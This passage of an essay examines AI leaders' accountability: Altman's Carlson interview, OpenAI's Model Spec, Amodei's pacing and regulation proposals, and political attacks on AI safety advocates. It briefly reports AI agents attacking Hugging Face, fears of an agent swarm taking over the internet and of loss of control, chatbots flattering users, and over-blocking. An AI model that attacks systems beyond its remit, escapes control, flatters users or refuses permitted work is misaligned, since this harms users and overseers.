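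Altman also relied on standards other than the average view. He said ChatGPT shouldn't call a user immoral or stupid for disapproving of gay people, a principle of individual freedom that would apply whatever the average view was. When Carlson asked about assisted dying, Altman said he could imagine ChatGPT mentioning it to terminally ill people in countries where it is legal, which defers to national law. He added that he was thinking on the spot and might change his mind.

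Pirate Wires (2025), a technology publication, put ChatGPT's audience at some 700 million people a week. OpenAI's chief executive was working out his answer to one of the hardest questions in medical ethics as he spoke. He was thinking aloud, not setting policy, and listeners would have learned less from a rehearsed answer. Still, the exchange supports Carlson's suspicion that a great deal depends on the judgment of a few people.

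### Who chose the rules

Carlson asked who, specifically, had decided that one thing is better than another. Altman asked whether he wanted their names, then said he doesn't like to "dox" (publicly identify) his team. He said OpenAI has a group that works on the model's behaviour, but "the person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me", because he or the board can overrule a decision.

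A user of OpenAI's forum made the same demand in *Who exactly created the Model Spec, and why is there no transparency?*, asking for the authors' names and positions. Someone replied that adding the names would be an improvement. A few names are public. Jason Wolfe, who works on the rules, gave an interview on OpenAI's podcast. StationLM's *OpenAI Podcast*, an automated summary that may contain errors, credits Joanne Jang and John Schulman with starting the project in 2024.

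According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the rules or propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and a broad group from different departments approves each final update. Publishing dozens of names could expose employees to harassment without showing who settled a disputed rule, which is a reasonable defence of Altman's refusal. OpenAI could still publish the job titles of the people who approve a change, or record their disagreements.

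OpenAI's account also leaves out the power Altman claimed. It describes a process in which "real consensus is often possible" but doesn't mention that the chief executive or the board can overrule the result. Carlson got a more informative answer on this point in a few minutes than OpenAI gave six months later in a long article.

Carlson learned less about the moral philosophers, because he didn't ask who they were or what they had advised. Altman may well have consulted hundreds of them, but when OpenAI published the first version of the rules, it mentioned "inputs from domain experts" without naming them or saying how many there were. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reported that OpenAI had also consulted the public, in pilot studies where about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. They were not a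 representative sample, but their views led to some changes.

### The catechism

Near the end of the interview, Carlson told Altman that the technology is "obviously a religion", because people assume it is more powerful than they are and look to it for guidance. He said that he consults his closest friends, his wife and God about difficult decisions, and that AI gives a more certain answer than any person can. He did not object to religions as such. A religion, he said, publishes its doctrine in a catechism, so people know what it is for and against. In his view, ChatGPT also stands for something, but it guides people "in a kind of stealthy way" towards conclusions they may not notice they are reaching. He asked why OpenAI didn't publish its position on everything.

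Altman answered that it does, in a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. He had a good case, since OpenAI had published a first draft with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) in May 2024, 16 months before the interview, and invited two weeks of public comment. In February 2025, OpenAI announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and put the text in the public domain, so anyone can copy or adapt it.

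The Spec is mostly a system for deciding whose instructions count. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by five levels of authority, called the chain of command. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

| Level | Who sets the instruction | Can a user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | No | No help with making a bomb |
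| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | No | Different rules for users of different ages |
| Developer | A business building a product on OpenAI's model, or a default in the Spec | Not if the business has given the instruction | A maths tutor that gives hints but not the answer |
| User | The person using the model, or a default in the Spec | Yes, by asking explicitly | Being truthful and objective |
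| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | Yes, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |

In one of OpenAI's examples of how the rules apply, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan. If it first asks the user to justify selling tobacco, it breaks the rule against being judgmental. A strict Christian or a lung specialist might prefer the answer OpenAI treats as wrong. So the rules do favor some values over others, mainly the user's freedom to decide within limits on serious harm. Altman understated this when he told Carlson that ChatGPT shouldn't be "for or against things". The rules also forbid any help with genocide, torture or mass surveillance.

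OpenAI openly states that one of its three goals for the Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm.

OpenAI argues that the chain of command keeps it from becoming a moral authority. It says that training models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is partly convincing, because a model that defers to users on most matters imposes less than one that judges every request. But the company still decides which rules nobody may override, and it acknowledges in the same article that intelligence alone can't settle questions of value.

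Carlson was therefore wrong that people can't find out what ChatGPT stands for, but his question about criteria remains unanswered. The Spec contains rules and many reasons for them, but no argument that would convince an admirer of Sade. Perhaps no company should attempt such an argument. Philosophers have never agreed on the foundation of ethics, and a chief executive who said his staff had found it would be claiming far more moral authority than Altman did.

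### What the Spec leaves out

OpenAI describes the Spec as an account of the behaviour it wants, and it keeps the right to change how it produces that behaviour. The company says the public version "may not include every detail" but is "fully consistent" with what it intends. It does not try to publish every internal policy distinction or its full training method. The Spec also doesn't cover other parts of the product, such as memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. Pirate Wires therefore went too far in calling the Spec a transparent accounting of how ChatGPT works.

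OpenAI and other businesses can add instructions to a conversation without the user knowing, and some models reason in text that users see only in summary, if at all. OpenAI has promised never to use such instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. This promise directly addresses Carlson's fear of stealthy guidance, but users have to trust the company to keep it.

The models don't fully follow the Spec either. OpenAI says it usually writes the rules up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. In March 2026 it released tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and reported that newer models comply better. Outsiders can inspect the test scenarios, but OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests.

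### How the Spec has changed

OpenAI deliberately rewrites its guidelines for model behaviour every few months, which would be odd for a religious doctrine. The 2024 draft listed benefiting humanity as one of three broad objectives for the model's behaviour. By 2026, OpenAI was saying that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want models to pursue it on their own. The 2024 draft also advised the model not to try to change anyone's mind. In its example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model ends by saying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. Later versions have a section called "Seek the truth together".

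OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the more recent revisions:

- On 12 September 2025, two days after the Carlson interview, OpenAI created the separate root level and added a section headed "No other objectives", which includes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.
- In October it extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model.
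- In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. They tell the model to encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults.
- In August 2026 it clarified how the model should treat relationships with teenagers and how it should respond to false premises.

The September revision almost certainly was not a response to Carlson, since it drew on an earlier public consultation, and OpenAI does not attribute any of the others to him. But the list is still relevant to his argument because it covers decisions about friendship, truth and the care of children. OpenAI made these decisions publicly and explained them, but no one outside the company had a vote.

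### Is Altman accountable because he says so?

Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor, a forum and possible consequences. Altman's offer supplies the actor, which has some value in a company where dozens of people write the rules, because outsiders otherwise struggle to find anyone responsible. British ministers similarly answer for decisions by civil servants whom the public never hears about.

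Ministers, however, answer to Parliament, which can summon them repeatedly and bring down their government. The only comparable body Altman named was his own board. Carlson could question him and viewers could judge his answers, but Altman didn't have to agree to the interview, and neither Carlson nor his audience could make him change a rule. Altman also said users had sometimes persuaded OpenAI that it was blocking too much, which is to the company's credit, but OpenAI chooses which complaints to accept.

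A lawsuit at the time, in which the parents of a 16-year-old boy claimed that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself, came much closer to the definition of accountability. A judge can order a company such as OpenAI to produce documents and pay damages whether or not its chief executive feels responsible. OpenAI strengthened its rules on self-harm and teenagers over the following months, though it did not give the lawsuit as the reason in its notes.

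Altman showed accountability as a virtue by accepting blame in advance and not shifting it to his staff. But saying "Hold me accountable" does not create a mechanism for doing so, and most of Carlson's viewers had no way to hold him accountable.

### The murder allegation and the coverage

Carlson also alleged that someone had murdered Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law. He said Balaji's mother believed Altman had ordered the killing, but said he was not himself accusing Altman of anything. Altman said he believed Balaji had killed himself. The San Francisco Office of the Chief Medical Examiner's *Cause and Manner of Death Report* (2025) lists the manner of death as suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that city police and medical examiners had confirmed that finding in February, seven months before the interview, in a joint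 response to a lawsuit by Balaji's parents.

The allegation took up about five minutes, and much of the press led with it. The Daily Beast's headline, *Tucker Carlson Asks CEO If He Ordered Employee’s Murder*, left out everything else. AllSides' *Tucker Carlson Presses Sam Altman Over OpenAI Whistleblower Death* (2025), a news roundup, mentioned ChatGPT's moral framework only further down, in a list of other topics. Carlson had encouraged this by putting the "mysterious death" in the episode's title.

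By the next day Elon Musk had joined in, declaring that Balaji "was murdered". Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory* that this contradicted the authorities' findings. Musk runs a rival AI company and was then suing OpenAI, and Altman had called him Carlson's friend in the interview. Bannon counts Musk among the oligarchs, but Carlson asked only about his quarrel with Altman, and Musk could then use the broadcast against a competitor.

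Some journalists reported the rest of the interview. About an hour after the story on Musk, Fortune published another, also by Roytburg, on the moral framework and Altman's offer to take responsibility. It didn't mention Balaji. Its headline was Altman's remark that he hadn't had a good night's sleep since ChatGPT launched, and the story compared him to Frankenstein. This coverage was more serious, but it too was largely about one man's state of mind. Pirate Wires described the Balaji exchange as secondary to a more interesting argument about whether AI should follow Christian, American or Western principles, but also said it was a large part of why the interview went viral. The allegation may therefore have drawn more listeners to the argument about ChatGPT's morals, while giving everyone else a reason to dismiss the whole interview as conspiracy theory.

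Carlson asked whether OpenAI had ever used copyrighted material without paying the owner. Altman didn't answer yes or no, but said that the company trains on publicly available information and is cautious about what ChatGPT will reproduce. Carlson then moved on to Balaji's death instead of pressing Altman on copyright, which was the complaint Balaji had made.

### Ross Douthat and Peter Thiel

Questions to technology magnates about God don't come only from populists. In June 2025 Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, interviewed Peter Thiel on his podcast. Thiel is an investor and a cofounder of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. He isn't the chief executive of an AI company and doesn't write a chatbot's rules, so Douthat was asking about Thiel's beliefs and hopes.

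According to d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Thiel told Douthat that the Antichrist, the false ruler of Christian prophecy, would rise by stoking fear of AI, nuclear weapons and environmental disaster. This theory redirects the charge of elite power from people who build dangerous machines to people who promise to protect the world from them. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* complained in its headline that the *Times* hadn't thought to ask whether Thiel himself fitted the part. Douthat did suggest that such a ruler might use the tools Thiel was building, and Thiel said he didn't think he was doing that.

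In the exchange that people remembered, Douthat asked whether Thiel wanted the human race to survive, and Thiel hesitated before saying yes. According to Know Your Meme's *What's With All The Memes About Peter Thiel Being The 'Antichrist'?* (2025), he seemed to be choosing his words carefully, and jokes about the interview spread within days. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* took the pause as proof that Thiel "loves ideas more than people".

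Thiel's pause is weak evidence that he is indifferent to human extinction. He hopes that technology will transform human beings, so he may have hesitated because he wasn't sure whether greatly altered descendants would count as the human race. Others might find that answer just as alarming, but it isn't indifference to extinction. His later lectures and essays are better evidence of his views because he had time to choose his words. Fortune (2026) lists two private lecture series on the Antichrist, in San Francisco and near the Vatican, and two essays in the Catholic-leaning journal *First Things*.

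Douthat and Carlson both got their most memorable material from a simple question that their guests had apparently not prepared for. Douthat based his on Thiel's own theory, which made it harder for Thiel to dismiss as hostile or ignorant. He also made no criminal allegation, so even the mockery afterwards was about something Thiel had said. Carlson has recorded another episode, with the investor Kevin O'Leary, whose title refers to a "Dystopian AI Future". Unlike O'Leary and Thiel, Altman decides how ChatGPT behaves, so his interview is better evidence about who holds power over the technology.

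### Facts that a host can't check

A chief executive can say in an interview who makes a decision and try to justify it, but other answers depend on records that the audience can't see. When Carlson asked whether OpenAI could sell what people type into ChatGPT, Altman said that its privacy policy forbids this and that he didn't think it would even be legal. He also said he believed the company had never passed the information to anyone except under a subpoena, but promised to double-check. A regulator could have asked for the company's contracts to check these answers.

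The same limit applies to technical safeguards. Altman explained that early versions of ChatGPT, if asked when "President Tucker Carlson" was born, would guess a year because the question implied that he had been president. He said OpenAI had mostly trained this fault out. His explanation is clear and plausible, but only tests on many questions could show how often the fault remains, and Carlson had no test results to put to Altman.

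Intentions are even harder to judge. Carlson complained that Altman seemed "totally unbothered" by his moral responsibilities and asked him to describe his torment. Altman then talked about sleepless nights and about people who had used ChatGPT before killing themselves. He may have been sincere, but someone who wanted to rule the world could also claim to sleep badly, and well-meaning people can come across as cold.

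After Altman said that the company's board could overrule him, Carlson's next remark was about Altman's age. Carlson could at least have asked who sits on the board, who appoints them, and whether they have ever reversed one of Altman's decisions about ChatGPT's morals.

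## What AI company leaders answer

Altman told Carlson that he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a few people or companies, but now expects it to make billions of users more capable. Some other leaders say that someone worse would build the technology if they stopped. Others ask for laws that would restrain them along with their competitors.

### AI will spread power

Altman cites as evidence that people are already using chatbots to start businesses and come up with new knowledge, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He says he would find it much scarier if a small number of people got "a ton more power", and adds that the trajectory could shift again.

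The argument is strongest for people who have never had much expert help. A billionaire has always had lawyers, doctors and programmers on call. A chatbot that does a fair part of those experts' work for a shopkeeper narrows the gap between the two, even though the billionaire can use it too.

Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case in July 2025 in a short letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wants everyone to have a superintelligent assistant that helps them pursue their own goals. He wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole. Hawley fears a similar future, but Zuckerberg blames only his competitors for it.

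But using a service doesn't give people control over it. Electricity has made nearly everyone more capable than their great-grandparents were, but it gives them no say in how the power company is run. They rarely mind, partly because regulators watch the company and partly because it only supplies power. A chatbot answers people's questions, and its owner can change the answers. Altman told Carlson that he loses most sleep over very small decisions about the model's behaviour, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it. He had noticed people picking up ChatGPT's rhythm and frequent dashes, which nobody at OpenAI had intended.

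Power over other people is also relative. Suppose AI makes each user twice as capable and the company that owns it a hundred times as capable. The users are better off, but weaker in any dispute with the company. A user who produces more with AI gains bargaining power only while the work still needs a person. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects AI eventually to do everything, which would take away the leverage he thinks democracy depends on.

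Wide use of AI would spread power if users could easily leave or run the system themselves. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come closest to this. Meta used to be their best-known American promoter, but Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Altman relies more on people's ability to leave. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written in November 2026, he and Greg Brockman argue that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition does protect users from one bad owner, but it protects them less well from a handful of owners who all want the same thing.

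Altman also seems less confident than he was. In August 2026, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that he was worried about powerful companies dominating AI development.

If Altman's original forecast is right, AI leaders won't rule ordinary people, who will be too capable and have too many alternatives. But that doesn't answer the complaint that nobody elected him, and people could stop him only by using another company's product. When Carlson raised totalitarian control, Altman proposed an "AI privilege" that would keep the government from obtaining people's conversations with a chatbot, just as it can't obtain what they tell their doctor. This would be a real protection against the state, but OpenAI would still have the conversations.

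### Rivals would build it anyway

Amodei, who makes this argument most fully, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

In his January essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of perhaps 50 million AIs, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Today's autocrats need many people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane those people will be. An autocrat who controlled these AIs wouldn't need them. Each generation of AI can also help design the next, so whoever is ahead might extend their lead until nobody could catch up. Amodei concludes that an authoritarian state must not get there first, and he calls blocking the sale of advanced chips to China perhaps the most important single measure.

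Amodei (2026) makes a different argument about careless companies at home. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company makes others more careful. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

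The case for staying in the race holds only if several things are true. Someone else must be able and determined to build the technology whatever Anthropic does, and be likely to use it worse. Anthropic's presence must improve its rivals more than it spurs them on, and there must be no workable agreement that would stop everyone. The evidence for determined rivals is good. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei estimates the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of China. The evidence that Anthropic improves its rivals comes mostly from Amodei.

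The obvious populist reply is that every competitor can make the same argument. Musk helped start OpenAI and Amodei used to work there, and both now run companies that compete with it. A Chinese executive could tell his own public that Americans must not build powerful AI first. Bannon already thinks the danger from China is real, but that oligarchs also use it as an excuse for staying huge.

The argument may still be right despite this answer, because in an arms race each side can be correct that stopping alone would be dangerous. But if careful and reckless leaders can both use the argument, it can't help an outsider tell them apart. It is also a better argument for a law or a treaty, which would bind the others too, than for trusting any one company.

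Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI's development, disputes the assumption that no agreement is possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. America would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so a slowdown in America alone wouldn't be enough. Amodei also wants the two governments to coordinate, but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

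Leaders who make the argument from rivals concede much of the elite-power charge. Who builds the technology first matters so much only if the builder could use it to dominate everyone else, which is what the populists say. The argument also implies that no company can safely stop by itself. These leaders disagree with the populists about whether Americans like Amodei are the people to fear most. Their argument is hard to reconcile with Altman's forecast, because if AI gives power to whoever uses it, a short Chinese lead should not be a catastrophe.

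### What Amodei says about companies like his own

*The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors most likely to use AI to seize or abuse power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, then democracies competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies come fourth, which Amodei calls "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one.

Amodei points out that the companies control the data centres, understand the models better than anyone and reach millions of people every day. They lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state, so much of what they would have to do to become a private tyranny would be illegal, or at least very suspicious. But a company could use its chatbot to "brainwash" its users, and he wants the public to be alert to that. He also thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough, because its purpose is to protect shareholders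 and prevent abuses such as fraud. If Amodei is right, Altman's board, which Altman told Carlson could overrule him, is not much of a safeguard.

In January, Amodei said it "may" be valuable for companies to promise publicly not to stockpile military hardware, let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products as propaganda. These promises are sensible and address the populists' fears unusually directly.

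Amodei goes nearly as far as Sanders on concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 per cent of American GDP, or about $600 billion today, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei was writing. Amodei thinks AI could produce personal fortunes well into the trillions, and that a small group could then effectively control government policy. He favours more progressive taxation and warns other billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob", a word a populist could fairly object to. All of Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though donors still decide where their money goes.

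An AI chief executive has agreed in print that companies like his are a danger to self-government. But in January he still favoured limited rules, starting with transparency, until there was stronger evidence.

### The September call to slow down

By 12 September 2026 Amodei thought it had. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in the July incident that Sanders also cites, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Amodei thought that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

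He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Using the models of that period to study the dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan began with placing outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

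*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply from the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Parekh reports that Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, was less impressed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that competition. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He also argued that bank supervisors, whom Amodei had cited as a precedent, matter only because the government backs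 them with serious penalties.

### The law Amodei wants

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, goes some way to meet the objection about penalties. It outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier with five measures, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, sets out in more detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and not only when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
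2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check frontier models for dangers involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release or even an internal training run, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee and check that safety practices work as described.
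4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one.
5. A qualified agency would block models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but he prefers the fifth measure because it rewards a company for making its models safer. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei suggested that an existing federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was justified. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and compliance wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

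Parekh thinks the second and fifth measures together come close to a licence to train. A law like this would be a serious answer to the claim that no one can stop AI leaders, because their companies would need the government's permission to build their products. Anyone who asks for it also concedes that the present restraints aren't good enough.

The five measures in the outline do less to stop people from using AI to gain power. They mainly guard against models that escape control or help criminals, which is the side of the populist case that concerns accidents. If the owner of a perfectly safe and obedient model wanted to use it to manipulate voters, evaluators inside the company might notice, but none of the measures is aimed directly at the owner. The promises Amodei suggested in January about propaganda and unaccountable computing power come closer, but the five measures include neither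 those promises nor a tax.

### How far Anthropic binds itself

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan without waiting for Congress. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security.

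These steps involve real sacrifices, so they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But Amodei calls them experiments, and Anthropic can end them at any time. The company's shares also rose about 7 per cent when the market opened that day, so the steps weren't obviously bad for business.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essay. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had prepared. The draft would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that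 Anthropic promised to revise it. On 7 December Amodei conceded that the draft's limits on state laws were too broad and that the company shouldn't have presented the document as a complete bill. He promised that Anthropic would support all five of his measures, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏* (2026), a Chinese news report that reprints his post.

A better test will come when Anthropic has to take a position on a strict bill it didn't write. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may respond coldly. On the right, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes a cold reception outside Anthropic. The Patriot Post (2026), in *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'*, asks who would benefit most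 from Amodei's proposed rules. This is the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

### Where Altman differs

Altman backed the slowdown in September, but in October he told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on regulation. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits and for "people having the agency". He wouldn't give up those benefits or that agency for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. But he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control, from the harms he would accept.

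Altman also said that some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". The populists agree with him about this. But Amodei's published proposals don't call for a single laboratory, and an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's rules would apply only to the most advanced models.

The difference was clearer on 30 November, when both men published essays, days after AI leaders had argued publicly over human free will. Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with companies proving their safeguards before each further step. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want the laboratories to agree on these limits. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most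 capable models in September. But Parekh found no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement in the essay. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

That criticism is a little harsh, because a limit that companies agree to and measure is still a limit. But the same companies would set it, raise it and decide whether anyone had broken it, so someone who fears that AI leaders answer to no one would have little reason to feel reassured.

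## How Trump's allies turn the charge on AI safety advocates

President Trump's allies make a similar charge against the people who say AI is dangerous, describing them as an unelected elite that looks down on ordinary Americans and wants power over them. They call this elite "effective altruism", after a movement to do the most good with given resources. Since September 2026 they have made Dario Amodei its public face.

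### Effective altruism and the September memo

Effective altruism goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least 10 per cent of one's income to effective charities, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. Some members, known as longtermists, came to think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, and AI safety became one of their main concerns. The movement's reputation suffered when its most famous donor, the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud.

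Effective altruists are easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70 per cent of them leaned left, 75 per cent were white and their average age was 32. In mid-September 2026, just after Amodei called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety comes from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

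The following week a memo began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy. In *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, they attribute it to an unnamed political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The memo is therefore better evidence of what one ally wanted Trump to think than of official policy.

In the memo, the adviser portrays effective altruism as a fringe, cultish collective that "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists fund work on the welfare of farmed shrimp.) The adviser names Amodei among the people who built the network, along with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. The adviser calls these ties "the Anthropic knot". The adviser also brings up abortion, veganism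 and rights for "digital minds", but doesn't directly connect Amodei with any of them.

The idea of a pipeline has some truth to it. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to effective altruism, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. The claim that Amodei was a founder of the movement is much weaker, since Ord and MacAskill started it. Curi and Caputo's sources say critics single him out because his politics and his focus on safety make him an easy foil.

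### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI and crypto "czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, makes a more serious argument. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Vice President Vance had voiced a similar suspicion that February, when he suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

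The argument starts from the fixed costs of complying with rules. Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year. That is 4 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but about 0.03 per cent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. A start-up with no revenue could not pay. A licensing requirement helps established firms even more, because newcomers have to wait for permission to compete.

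Sacks's allies extend the charge to AI safety groups. In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson says a new agency would need experts, and he expects them to come from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund. He argues that public fear makes politicians want such an agency, so it increases the influence of both Anthropic and the nonprofits. As a precedent, he cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier.

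Erickson says Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote nearly all of this column after he asked it to bring the separate points together. Claude's agreement adds little to the evidence, since chatbots often agree with the person prompting them. But it suggests that Anthropic hasn't trained Claude to defend the company no matter what.

Sacks's charge is in tension with the memo, because businessmen who cynically exaggerate a danger for profit are not cultists who believe in it. On a March 2026 podcast quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, Sacks allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological. He said its policies would be regulatory capture regardless, because they create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". This is the best version of his argument, since it doesn't require him to prove that anyone is lying.

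Sacks found new grounds for criticism in Amodei's September essay, which cited antitrust law as a reason for the government to mediate or at least enable talks between companies. He told the companies to stop pretending that they needed the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Amodei had also named METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as a suitable inspector, but Sacks disputed its independence, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also argued that a company doesn't need Washington's permission to slow down.

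Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone. But according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. So Amodei would have needed the government's help whether his goal was to form a cartel or to make the technology safer.

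Sacks is less convincing about Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic on 8 September helped set off that month's alarm. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" it. Erickson's evidence is that the *Wall Street Journal* published the story 18 minutes before Coxon announced it, that the first three accounts to promote the announcement belonged to people whose groups receive money through an Anthropic investor's fund, and that Coxon once held a scholarship from another investor's foundation. But people who resign in protest often talk to a reporter first, and almost everyone in a field with few funders has a tie to one of them. Coxon had also said the industry was "gambling with our lives", and it would be strange for Anthropic to arrange such criticism just before selling shares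 to the public.

### Who pays for AI safety work

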